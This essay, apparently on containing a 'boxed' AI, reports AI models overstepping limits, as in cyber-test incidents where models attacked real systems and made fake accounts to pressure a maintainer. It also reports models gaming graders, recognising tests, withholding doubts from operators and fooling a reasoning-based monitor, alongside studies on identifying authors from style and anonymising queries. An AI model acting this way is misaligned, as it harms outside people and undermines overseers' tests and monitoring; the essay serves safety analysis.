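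The objection is a good one. Suppose a model names Piper as the writer of 90% of her own texts and 30% of her friends' texts. It is then only three times as likely to name her when she is the writer as when a friend is, so naming her provides about 1.6 bits of evidence that she wrote the text. To measure a model's skill, researchers have to count how often it names somebody wrongly as well as how often it is right.

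Patrick Stevens, who is much less famous than Piper, reports in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 identified him from a short prompt that included two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a martial art he had hardly ever mentioned online. It succeeded about 90% of the time on the first day and about 15% of the time the next day, under what he thought were the same conditions.

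Several readers of *Claude knows who you are* could not reproduce the result, and their attempts revealed some hidden sources of information. A user's saved instructions carry over into Claude's incognito mode. One reader in Bengaluru found that Claude's hidden instructions included his approximate location. Another reader's Claude failed to recognise Stevens until told that the writer was British, and then named him at the first attempt. So one extra fact, worth only a few bits, could determine whether Claude identified the writer.

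Desai and colleagues found the same kind of leak in an early run of their larger study. Claude Code, a programming tool, passed the account holder's email address to Claude, which quoted it when it named the account holder as the author. The researchers ran their main tests on human writers through programming interfaces that don't supply such details.

People may also be more likely to report the test's successes than its failures. One of Stevens's readers imagined a thousand people trying the test every week, with ten succeeding and announcing the end of anonymity while the other 990 said nothing. Individual stories can't rule this out. A reader of Piper's article suggested another explanation, that Claude had learned from its training data that Piper often plays this guessing game. That might make her name a good guess for any text someone submits as a test.

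### Thousands of texts and no list of names

Desai and colleagues avoided the selection problem by choosing large sets of texts before testing. Their result for anonymous conference reviews was part of a wider comparison, in which Claude Fable 5.2 saw only one text in each test and had no web access or list of candidates.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 named the author |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reviews for the 2020 conference | 15,136 | 55% |
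| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56% |
| Recent papers on language technology | 120 | 46% |
| Recent stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% |
| Recent Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% |
| Recent reviews from open-review journals | 1,559 | 21% |

For papers, naming any one co-author counted as a success, but for Reddit the model had to give the exact username. The low score for journal reviews is partly due to AI writing, since a detector attributed about half of them to AI. Among the remaining reviews, Fable 5.2 named 39% of the reviewers.

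The models could not have memorised who wrote the 2020 reviews, because the conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities. But the models had probably been trained on a lot of the reviewers' other work. To estimate how much, Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name and had it rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and for none by people it rated 0.

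Identification rates also rose with other measures of exposure. Fable 5.2 identified 2% of Reddit comments by people who had posted nothing else in that community during the previous year, and 69% by people with more than 500 posts. It identified 4% of stories by authors with no profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and all of those by authors with more than 10,000 ratings.

When Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% on the recent texts, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of all its answers gave a wrong name with a stated confidence of 80% or more. These results bear on Mills's objection, because they are hard to explain if the model merely names the best-known writer in each niche. They also mean that an AI could act on only those guesses that were likely to be right.

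More reasoning raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit accounts it rated a little familiar, from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy was zero at every setting except the highest, where it was about 8%.

Newer models are also better at this. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 17% of the Reddit comments, and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released less than two months later, identified 31%. A refusal is not good evidence that a model can't do it. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 comments when Desai and colleagues asked through Claude Code, but for only 14 when they asked through the programming interface.

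### Longer texts and shorter lists

Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, though there were only about 30 stories in each group. Among the private reviews, it correctly attributed 68% of the full reviews and 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write. Only two people wrote all the summaries, so their habits may explain some of the difference.

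A list of candidates also helps. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, along with 2,000 of the reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. This means the model identified about nine in ten of the reviews whose authors were on the list.

A gatekeeper could be one of a much smaller group. Suppose eight engineers, one British and seven American, have access to a boxed AI and are equally likely to have written a question that contains "tonnes". In the earlier example, that word was 18 times as likely to come from a British engineer as from an American one. The odds that the British engineer wrote the question are therefore 18 to 7, a probability of 72%. Among 3,672 equally likely candidates, a clue that favoured one person over each of the others by 18 to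 1 would raise that person's probability to only 0.5%.

The AI would need a way to know who the eight were. Even without their names, it could notice that several questions in a conversation probably came from the same British writer.

### Style, subject and memory

None of these accuracy figures measures style alone. *Truesight* proposes isolating style by shuffling sentences or keeping little besides function words, and by masking names and rewording the text. It also proposes having the same people write in several genres and including some volunteers who have never published anything. The existing studies include only some of these controls.

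| Texts | Length | Identifying details removed | Check on subject | Little-published writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating profiles and student essays | About 300 words for profiles | Profiles with words revealing sex | Set essay topics | Yes |
| LessWrong comments | About 300 words for Gwern's | None | Another comment on the same post | No |
| Hacker News accounts | Summary of many posts | Names, usernames and links | None | Not tested separately |
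| Unpublished drafts by Piper and her friends | From 125 words | None | Several genres | A few friends |
| Reviews, papers, stories and Reddit comments | At least 200 words for Reddit | Names, bylines and personal links | Subject-only tests for papers and journal reviews | Yes |

The most informative tests gave the model only a paper's subject. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that a detector had labelled human and gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords about each. They asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher working on that problem. At least one of the names belonged to a co-author 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When Opus 5.5 read the full text and guessed the authors, it reached 76%.

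So a model can guess fairly well who wrote a paper by knowing who studies what. The full text improves its guesses, but it provides more technical detail as well as more of the writer's style. Researchers also cite themselves often, and Desai and colleagues left those citations in.

Reviews are different, because people review other people's work. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, and 28% of the time from the review itself. The paper's subject therefore explains very little of the result, but a review also contains opinions, technical arguments and reading suggestions. Reviewers cited their own work in only 106 of the 1,559 reviews. Among journal reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of those with such citations and 17% of the rest.

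The models' explanations suggest that content matters a lot. Fable 5.2 was more likely to be right when it mentioned a reviewer's technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and more likely to be wrong when it mentioned the review's layout. In one correct answer, it combined four clues that would not have been enough individually: the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, an unusual reading of an economic paradox, British spelling and slightly non-native grammar.

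These explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer. Piper found some of them absurd. For example, Claude claimed that effective altruists, members of a charity movement she writes about, famously love the film she had reviewed. Desai and colleagues had a model check factual claims in other models' explanations against web searches, and about 96% of the claims it could assess were accurate. But even an accurate claim about a writer may have had nothing to do with the guess.

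In *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, Ben Werdmüller describes a small test that is consistent with this. Claude recognised him from a few paragraphs about independent social networks, which he writes about regularly, but not from a passage of his short fiction. His fiction may have a different style, or there may be too little of it online.

When Desai and colleagues had Gemini rewrite texts to hide the author's style, accuracy fell but stayed well above zero, so some of the identifying information must be in the content. The function-word experiment by Stropkay and colleagues, which used whole novels, is still the clearest evidence that style alone can identify an author.

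### Short technical questions

The girder question has 14 words. The passages from which models identified Piper and McArdle were about nine times as long, and Desai and colleagues included only Reddit comments of at least 200 words. None of these experiments measures what a model can infer from only the style of a single short question.

An informal test with GPT-3 used texts closer to that length. The model guessed who had written new tweets from accounts with more than 10,000 followers, and the right account was among its top three guesses more than 10% of the time. After roughly correcting for tweets that mentioned the writer's own name or organisation, the tester estimated an accuracy of about 10%. That is far above chance, but the test did not separate the effect of style from that of subject, and all the writers had large followings.

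In the discussion of *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens mentions a more striking case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 supposedly recognised a native Russian speaker from six ordinary English words. This may have been a false alarm, since an early version of the model tended to mistake users for Russian speakers.

A technical subject doesn't seem to protect the writer. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of comments in a Reddit community about the programming language C++ and 50% in one about programming languages generally, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because AI companies train on more text about programming. However, these comments were long enough to include opinions, which a plain request to check a girder doesn't contain.

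Several short questions can add up to a long text. Fifteen questions like the one about the girder come to 210 words, within the range that Desai and colleagues tested. One of Stevens's readers challenged Claude to identify him by asking only non-biographical questions. He answered each with about a paragraph, on subjects such as Galileo and software design, and Claude named him after the fifth answer. He had 20 years of public emails and code online. A boxed AI that can ask for clarification could collect text in the same way, and it could choose questions that help it tell the possible writers apart.

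The most striking successes involve people with a lot of published writing, and this may include the people who operate a box. They may well be AI researchers, many of whom will have published papers, code and forum posts. The 15,136 conference reviews came from the same profession. The risk varies a lot within that profession. In the private reviews, Opus 5.5 identified 66% of the full reviews by the two most senior researchers and 23% of those by the other four.

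To choose gatekeepers whom the boxed AI is less likely to identify, designers could give candidates' names to a different model and ask how familiar it is with each person. This would reveal nothing to the boxed AI. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 35% of journal reviews by people whom Gemini 4 Argon rated as fairly familiar, and 4.5% of those by people it rated as less familiar. A low rating doesn't guarantee that the boxed AI will fail to identify someone, especially if it is more capable than the model that gave the rating or has different training data.

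There is no good evidence that current models could recover the name of a gatekeeper with little published writing from one short technical question. They could probably still infer something about the person's nationality or profession, since a single word can carry several bits of information about either. They might also identify the gatekeeper's circle, as Claude did with Piper's friends. A boxed AI that mistook one employee of an AI company for a colleague would still have identified the right company.

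## What a model can do with what it infers

If an AI works out which company its gatekeeper works for, the leak matters only if the AI behaves differently because of it. Researchers can test for this by repeatedly sending a model two versions of a question that ask for the same thing but contain clues to different readers or circumstances. If the model gives each answer as often to one version as to the other, the clues don't affect how it answers that question.

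If the answers do differ, the model may have picked up a habit from human text, in which people who write differently also get different replies. This is unintended sensitivity, since the model isn't trying to achieve anything by it. In deliberate exploitation, the model chooses an answer for its effect on a particular reader, such as getting them to give it a better grade or let it out of the box. A gatekeeper should worry about both, but a model that exploits its guesses about the reader also has a reason to hide those guesses.

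### Telling a test from real use

People would probably test a boxed AI before deciding whether to release it, so the ability to recognize a test would be very useful to the AI. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from public benchmarks and others from real conversations or AI agents at work. Models judged how likely each one was to be a test. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Models were also much better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

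A score of 0.83 is enough to distort a test badly. A model with that score could, for example, suspect a test in 80% of tests and 30% of real uses. Suppose it misbehaves in one task out of five when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. It will then misbehave in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tests and 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of real uses, so the testers will underestimate the problem by a factor of 3.5. A model with the human score of 0.92 and the same 30% rate of false alarms could suspect about 93% of tests. It would misbehave in only 1.4% of tests, a tenth of its rate in real use.

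Needham and colleagues asked the models outright whether they were looking at a test, so the models' scores don't show that a model would consider the question unprompted or act on its guess. But some models soon began to raise the question themselves. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, quotes Claude Sonnet 4.5 telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

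By 2026, evaluation awareness was making test results hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether models facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated cybersecurity exercises on both models, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

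The scenarios were different, which may be the whole explanation. But GPT-6 Astra may also have recognised one or both scenarios as tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, left the model out of a later set of AISI experiments because it was so aware of being in a simulation that they couldn't trust the results. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should also consider the model's evaluation awareness. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, OpenAI reports more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

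A model can also recognise a test from the form of a question. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to the newsletter Natural 20, Claude Opus 4.6 made hundreds of failed attempts at one question, then analysed how it was constructed and decided that it looked artificial and might belong to a benchmark. The Decoder reports that Claude worked through a list of known benchmarks, checking 122 questions from one before ruling it out, until it identified BrowseComp and obtained the answers.

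Claude inferred that it was being tested, though nobody had told it so. A question written to be difficult apparently reads differently from one that somebody needs answered, much as an engineer's question reads differently from a layman's. Gatekeepers who invent problems to test a boxed AI could likewise reveal that they are testing it.

This was rare, however. pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reports that Claude found answers in benchmark materials for 11 of the 1,266 problems, but in only two runs did it work out that it was being tested. Most of the others were ordinary leaks, with the answers published in papers or blog posts. When Anthropic removed the leaks and reran the 11 problems, Claude still solved eight, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude also needed the web to confirm its guess, and a boxed AI wouldn't have web access.

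### Real systems attacked during tests

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

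All four happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
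| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered user records at a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Simulated, until it recognised the company and stopped |

Anthropic at first blamed the faulty setup more than the models. A model that believes it is in a simulation can reasonably assume that whatever it finds is part of the exercise. After further analysis, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and that some had reasoned in a biased way. It also regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

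The strongest evidence of bias concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result the original had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

Part of this gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read the instructions. If a model trusts its instructions enough to put the odds of a simulation at 99 to 1, it needs about 6.6 bits of evidence before it should consider the real internet equally likely. A detailed enough simulation would also explain most of the clues at once. Claude's training may also push it toward believing it is in a simulation, since many of the environments Anthropic trains it in are simulated.

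But Mythos 5 never tested its belief systematically, even though it had written early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that possibility, but fewer than 200 actions later, about 15% did.

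AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as was then standard in its cybersecurity tests, so the incident did not involve a fault in the containment. CyberScoop reports that two models took a total of 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious of these, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. AISI found that the attack caused no real-world harm.

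### Why knowing the truth was not enough

Anthropic and AISI both tested whether these models would have stopped if they had understood where they were. They edited the records of the incidents and let models continue from there in a simulation.

Anthropic added signs of a real system at the point where Mythos 5 was about to settle on its plan. In 88% of replays, up from about 11%, the model then wrote that its target might be real. But it took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, the same as before.

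Mythos 5 always dropped its original route when a single line in a result stated unambiguously that a machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Reminders about which systems were in bounds also worked, but they wore off quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% when it had come three turns earlier.

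Opus 4.7 responded instead to information about permission. It had already correctly inferred that its target was a real company, so a record showing that the business was years old made practically no difference. It acted against the target in 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. But it had wrongly assumed that it had permission. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

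Järviniemi and colleagues made up to 16 edits to the summary Mythos 5 used to track its work. The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

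One line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, whereas 16 edits failed in AISI's. The position of the warning could explain some of the difference. Anthropic put the line in the result the model had just received, while AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work, and the experiment with reminders shows how fast a warning can lose its effect. The two sets of replays also involved different attacks.

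Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. But a human who used such assistants would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model were merely bad at weighing evidence, it should sometimes have made mistakes in the other direction.

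Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven that AISI tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was more aware that somebody might be testing its conduct. So a model that recognises a simulation may behave better because it thinks someone is judging it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

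This also makes it hard to tell how much newer models have improved. In simulated exercises based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. These runs can't show whether the models would have held back if they had mistaken a real system for a fake one. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem.

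The incidents suggest a risk in keeping a boxed AI ignorant of its circumstances. If the box has a hole, an AI that can't tell tests from real use may treat the people outside as characters in an exercise. Chalmers's simulated world would carry the same risk, because its inhabitants would have learned to act where nothing they did could affect real people.

Reading the AI's reasoning might not reveal the danger. Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to an AI monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless acts. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the user's messages, the monitor flagged about 50%.

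Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

### Answers that depend on who seems to be asking

Writing style can affect a model's answers even when the model has no goal concerning the reader. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models short texts in African American English or Standard American English, none of which mentioned race. In one experiment, the models sentenced a hypothetical murderer to life in prison or death, given only one such text by the defendant. They chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the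 others. Yet when the researchers asked directly about Black people, the more recent models mostly gave favourable descriptions.

The newest of those models, GPT-4, is long out of date, but the problem continued in later ones. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that later models gave different medical advice, salary recommendations and even factual answers depending on signs of the user's race, sex or age. The early version of Claude that answered English questions in Russian is a milder example.

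All of this looks like unintended sensitivity. The models had nothing to gain from harsher sentences or replies in Russian, and their training is enough to explain both. It could still cause problems with a boxed AI. If the AI takes the person asking about a girder for a member of the public, it might leave out the calculation an engineer would need to check its answer.

There is also evidence that models adjust their answers to suit whoever is judging them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. It included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another.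 Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted.

The researchers supplied the models' belief about the grader, so this experiment shows what the models did with that belief, not whether they could have inferred it from the wording of a task. But models do seem to guess what graders want during ordinary training. In one example from its training, Mythos 5 worked out that the right answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the answer key probably listed 6.

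Anthropic used an AI classifier to look for cases where a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. The classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. The model guessed at the answer key in 15.5% of the flagged episodes, or roughly one in 200 to 300 of all training episodes. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, it reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whatever it was doing wrong. OpenAI calls a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded "verbalized metagaming".

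In these cases the exploitation was deliberate, at least in the sense that the models wrote down what they expected a grader to reward and acted on it. Nothing suggests that they had a larger plan. But a gatekeeper who rates a boxed AI's answers is also a grader. If the AI infers from the gatekeeper's questions that he prefers cheap bridges, and it was trained to please graders, it has a reason to overstate the strength of a girder.

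Who a model expects to read its answers may also affect what it admits. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's incident and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. That rose to 27% when the question came with a promise that the answer was private and the operators wouldn't read it. The model may withhold its doubts from operators, or the promise may have prompted more admissions by implying there was something to confess, even if the model was hiding nothing. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large.

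Mythos 5 was also inconsistent when questioned further. When it admitted some chance of causing harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew its admission and said everything was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or scaled back its actions. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2%, although it had received no new evidence. A gatekeeper who challenges a boxed AI may therefore get a more reassuring answer that the evidence doesn't justify.

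### Fitting an argument to the reader

An AI that can infer things about its reader might also use those inferences to argue more persuasively. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents, human and AI, received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

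With this personal information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of getting people to agree more with its side than a human opponent without it. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time, excluding ties (odds of 1.81 to 1). Without the information, its advantage over humans was too small to distinguish from chance.

In a much larger experiment, personal information made the models' arguments only slightly more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK, in conversations about 707 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased their effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training the models to persuade increased it by up to 51%, and changing their instructions by up to 27%. The instructions that worked best told the model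 to use many facts and pieces of evidence.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Salvi and colleagues spread 900 people over 12 versions of the debate, so their estimate is rough, and the true increase in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 161%. Their main figure also compares an AI that had personal information with humans who had none, so it combines the benefit of the information with any advantage GPT-4 had without it. The larger experiment is better evidence of what tailoring adds for an average reader.

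In both experiments, the researchers gave the models accurate information about people. A boxed AI would have to guess, and wrong guesses would reduce the benefit of tailoring its arguments. Suppose a trait has two possible values, and tailoring to the wrong one makes an argument less persuasive by as much as tailoring to the right one makes it more persuasive. If the AI guesses correctly with probability a, it keeps a fraction 2a − 1 of the full benefit. GPT-3.5's 79% accuracy on education in dating profiles would preserve 58% of the benefit, and Llama 3.1's 56% on gender in ordinary conversations would preserve only 12%. When the full benefit is less than one percentage point, very little remains in either case.

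These averages may be less reassuring for a particular gatekeeper. The experiments used broad facts, such as age and politics, and people's stated opinions. An AI that recognised a gatekeeper by name might know years of that person's published writing, including mentions of a parent's illness or a change of mind about AI risk. Offering to cure a parent's disease is very different from adjusting an argument to suit a 45-year-old graduate. Neither experiment tested anything that personal, and researchers could hardly do so ethically.

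The models in both experiments were also following instructions to persuade. The AISI incident is closer to a model choosing to pressure a gatekeeper, since a software project's maintainer controls what goes into it and nobody had told Mythos 5 to create fake accounts. In one of AISI's replays, it also planned around the AI tools it guessed the maintainer was using. It was deliberately using a guess about a particular person, although it based that guess on the project's files, not the person's writing style. Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents that the models had goals beyond their assigned task. Mythos 5 was trying to finish a cybersecurity exercise, and the maintainer was an obstacle to finishing it.

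## Removing style from queries

If gatekeepers can't stop a boxed AI from acting on its guesses about them, they can try to give it less to guess from by cleaning each query before sending it. The cleaning methods come mainly from work on protecting the privacy of patients and internet users, so most of the measurements come from texts much longer than a gatekeeper's question.

Suppose Ada, the engineer who types two spaces after every full stop, asks about her bridge. The table shows what each method might do to her query. The last three methods start from the version with corrected spelling.

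| Cleaning | What the AI receives | Clues left in the style |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Ada here from the Leeds office.  Will teh deck at Mill Lane still carry 40 tonnes if we leave out the second girder??" | All of them |
| Deleting names and places | "Will teh deck still carry 40 tonnes if we leave out the second girder??" | Typing slip, doubled question mark, "we", choice of words |
| Correcting spelling and punctuation | "Will the deck still carry 40 tonnes if we leave out the second girder?" | "We", choice of words |
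| Disguise by Ada herself | "Confirm deck capacity of 40 tonnes with second girder omitted." | Technical vocabulary, habits Ada doesn't know she has |
| Translation into German and back | "Will the deck still support 40 tonnes if we omit the second beam?" | "We", sentence structure |
| Rewriting by another AI model | "Can a bridge deck support a load of 40 tonnes after the removal of its second girder?" | Metric units, the other model's own style |

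### Deleting names and facts

The simplest cleaning software masks names, addresses, dates and similar items with tags or asterisks. It misses clues that take some knowledge to understand. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Reddit user who mentioned walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but "left shark" is a nickname from the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer was probably living there.

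Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 guess traits such as age, income and location from the comments of 426 Reddit users. Its guesses were right 86.7% of the time with the original comments and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked the comments.

The same tool did even less to hide the rest of a text's content. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, gave an attacker three facts about a patient, had it look for that patient in a set of masked records, and measured how much of the original record it could recover. The attacker recovered 74%, compared with 85% from records that nobody had cleaned, so masking reduced recovery by 11 percentage points. The figure for uncleaned records was below 100% partly because the attacker sometimes picked the wrong one. The figures were the same for real conversations with ChatGPT.

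Current models can use the remaining facts to name people. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated interviews from public information about real people and asked AI models to identify them, nearly always with web search. Across 12 combinations of model and settings, the average success rate on 143 interviews was 75.1%. It fell to 62.0% after software masked the names, and to 45.9% when a model also paraphrased the result. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases about a person's job and projects.

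These rates are high partly because Wen and Li used only interviews that at least one of the 12 models had already identified. A boxed AI also wouldn't have web search. The only one of the 12 without it, the fairly old GPT-4.1 Mini, succeeded 11.2% of the time on the original interviews and 5.6% after masking. But three newer models without search identified 15% to 28% of the full set of 822 unmasked interviews, so masking isn't sufficient even when the AI can't search the web.

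Wen and Li got better results by replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones, which brought the average down to 34.2%. Several models still named the right person, attributing the contradictions between the false facts and the rest of the interview to transcription errors.

Better software would find more of the clues, but probably never all of them. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that whether a phrase is private depends on context that the software doesn't have, so nobody can write a complete list of what to remove.

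### Changing the style by hand

Correcting spelling and punctuation completely removes a clue that consists of a single convention. If every query uses the spelling "colour", for example, the AI can't use that spelling to tell who wrote a query.

It leaves the choice of words alone, though, including the function words that identified most of the novelists in the earlier experiment. Word choice can also identify which AI wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a program to tell which of five chatbots had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was still right 95.1% of the time after they removed punctuation and formatting, and 88.9% of the time after they also shuffled the words.

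Writers can also disguise their style by writing unlike themselves or imitating somebody else. Brennan and Greenstadt, in *Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques*, asked people with no special knowledge of linguistics to try both, which took them about 30 to 40 minutes. When people simply wrote differently, software for recognising authors did no better than guessing. When they imitated a particular author, they fooled the software 68% to 91% of the time, depending on the technique it used. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial stylometry*, later released two collections of such writing, by 57 authors in total, for other researchers.

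These results are encouraging, but the software was much weaker than a current language model. Half an hour is also a long time to spend on a one-line question, and Ada can hide only the habits she knows about. A language model might save her time by doing the imitating, but this may not work, judging by the title of *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026).

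### Round-trip translation

Translating a query into another language and back changes some of the wording without any effort from the writer, but it can also distort the query's meaning. In the table, "girder" came back from German as "beam", which might make the AI think of a smaller part of the bridge.

In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Joss Armstrong (2026) measured how much of a writer's style survives translation, using AI models as the writers. (He is not the Armstrong who helped design the oracles.) His program identified which of seven models had written a passage about financial risk 98.7% of the time, and 96.7% after round-trip translation. Paraphrasing by another model reduced accuracy to 53.1%, and asking for the style of a company's official filings reduced it to 29.0%. Guessing would score about 14%. A person's habits may not survive translation as well as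 a model's, but translation hid so little in this test that it is a poor choice for removing style from queries to a boxed AI.

### Rewriting by a second model

A rewriting model works best when it is told what to hide. Staab and colleagues tried a model built only for paraphrasing, and it barely reduced the number of traits that GPT-4 could guess, while making the text much less useful. They then used GPT-4 both to guess the writer's traits from the text and to edit the passages that led to those guesses. They repeated this on the edited text, and after five rounds the final guesses were right 41.6% of the time.

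Xin and colleagues tested the same method on patient descriptions from medical exam questions. To measure how useful the text remained, they had a language model answer the questions from the cleaned descriptions.

| Cleaning | Reddit users' traits guessed correctly | Patient information recovered | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 85% | 69% |
| Masking with Microsoft's tool | 66% | 74% | 67% |
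| Repeated guessing and editing | 42% | 47% | 62% |

Without any patient description, the model still answered 44% of the exam questions correctly. The full description raised that by 25 percentage points, and the repeatedly edited version raised it by 18. Losing about a quarter of the benefit seems reasonable in exchange for hiding nearly half of the recoverable information, though an engineer asking about a bridge might not accept that loss.

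The edited comments revealed less than the 42% suggests, because some traits are easy to guess from the topic. GPT-4 could guess that someone discussing lipstick shades was a woman even when the writer didn't state it. Editing hid exact places much better than countries. After three rounds of editing, GPT-4 named the right city 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still named the right country 46.1% of the time.

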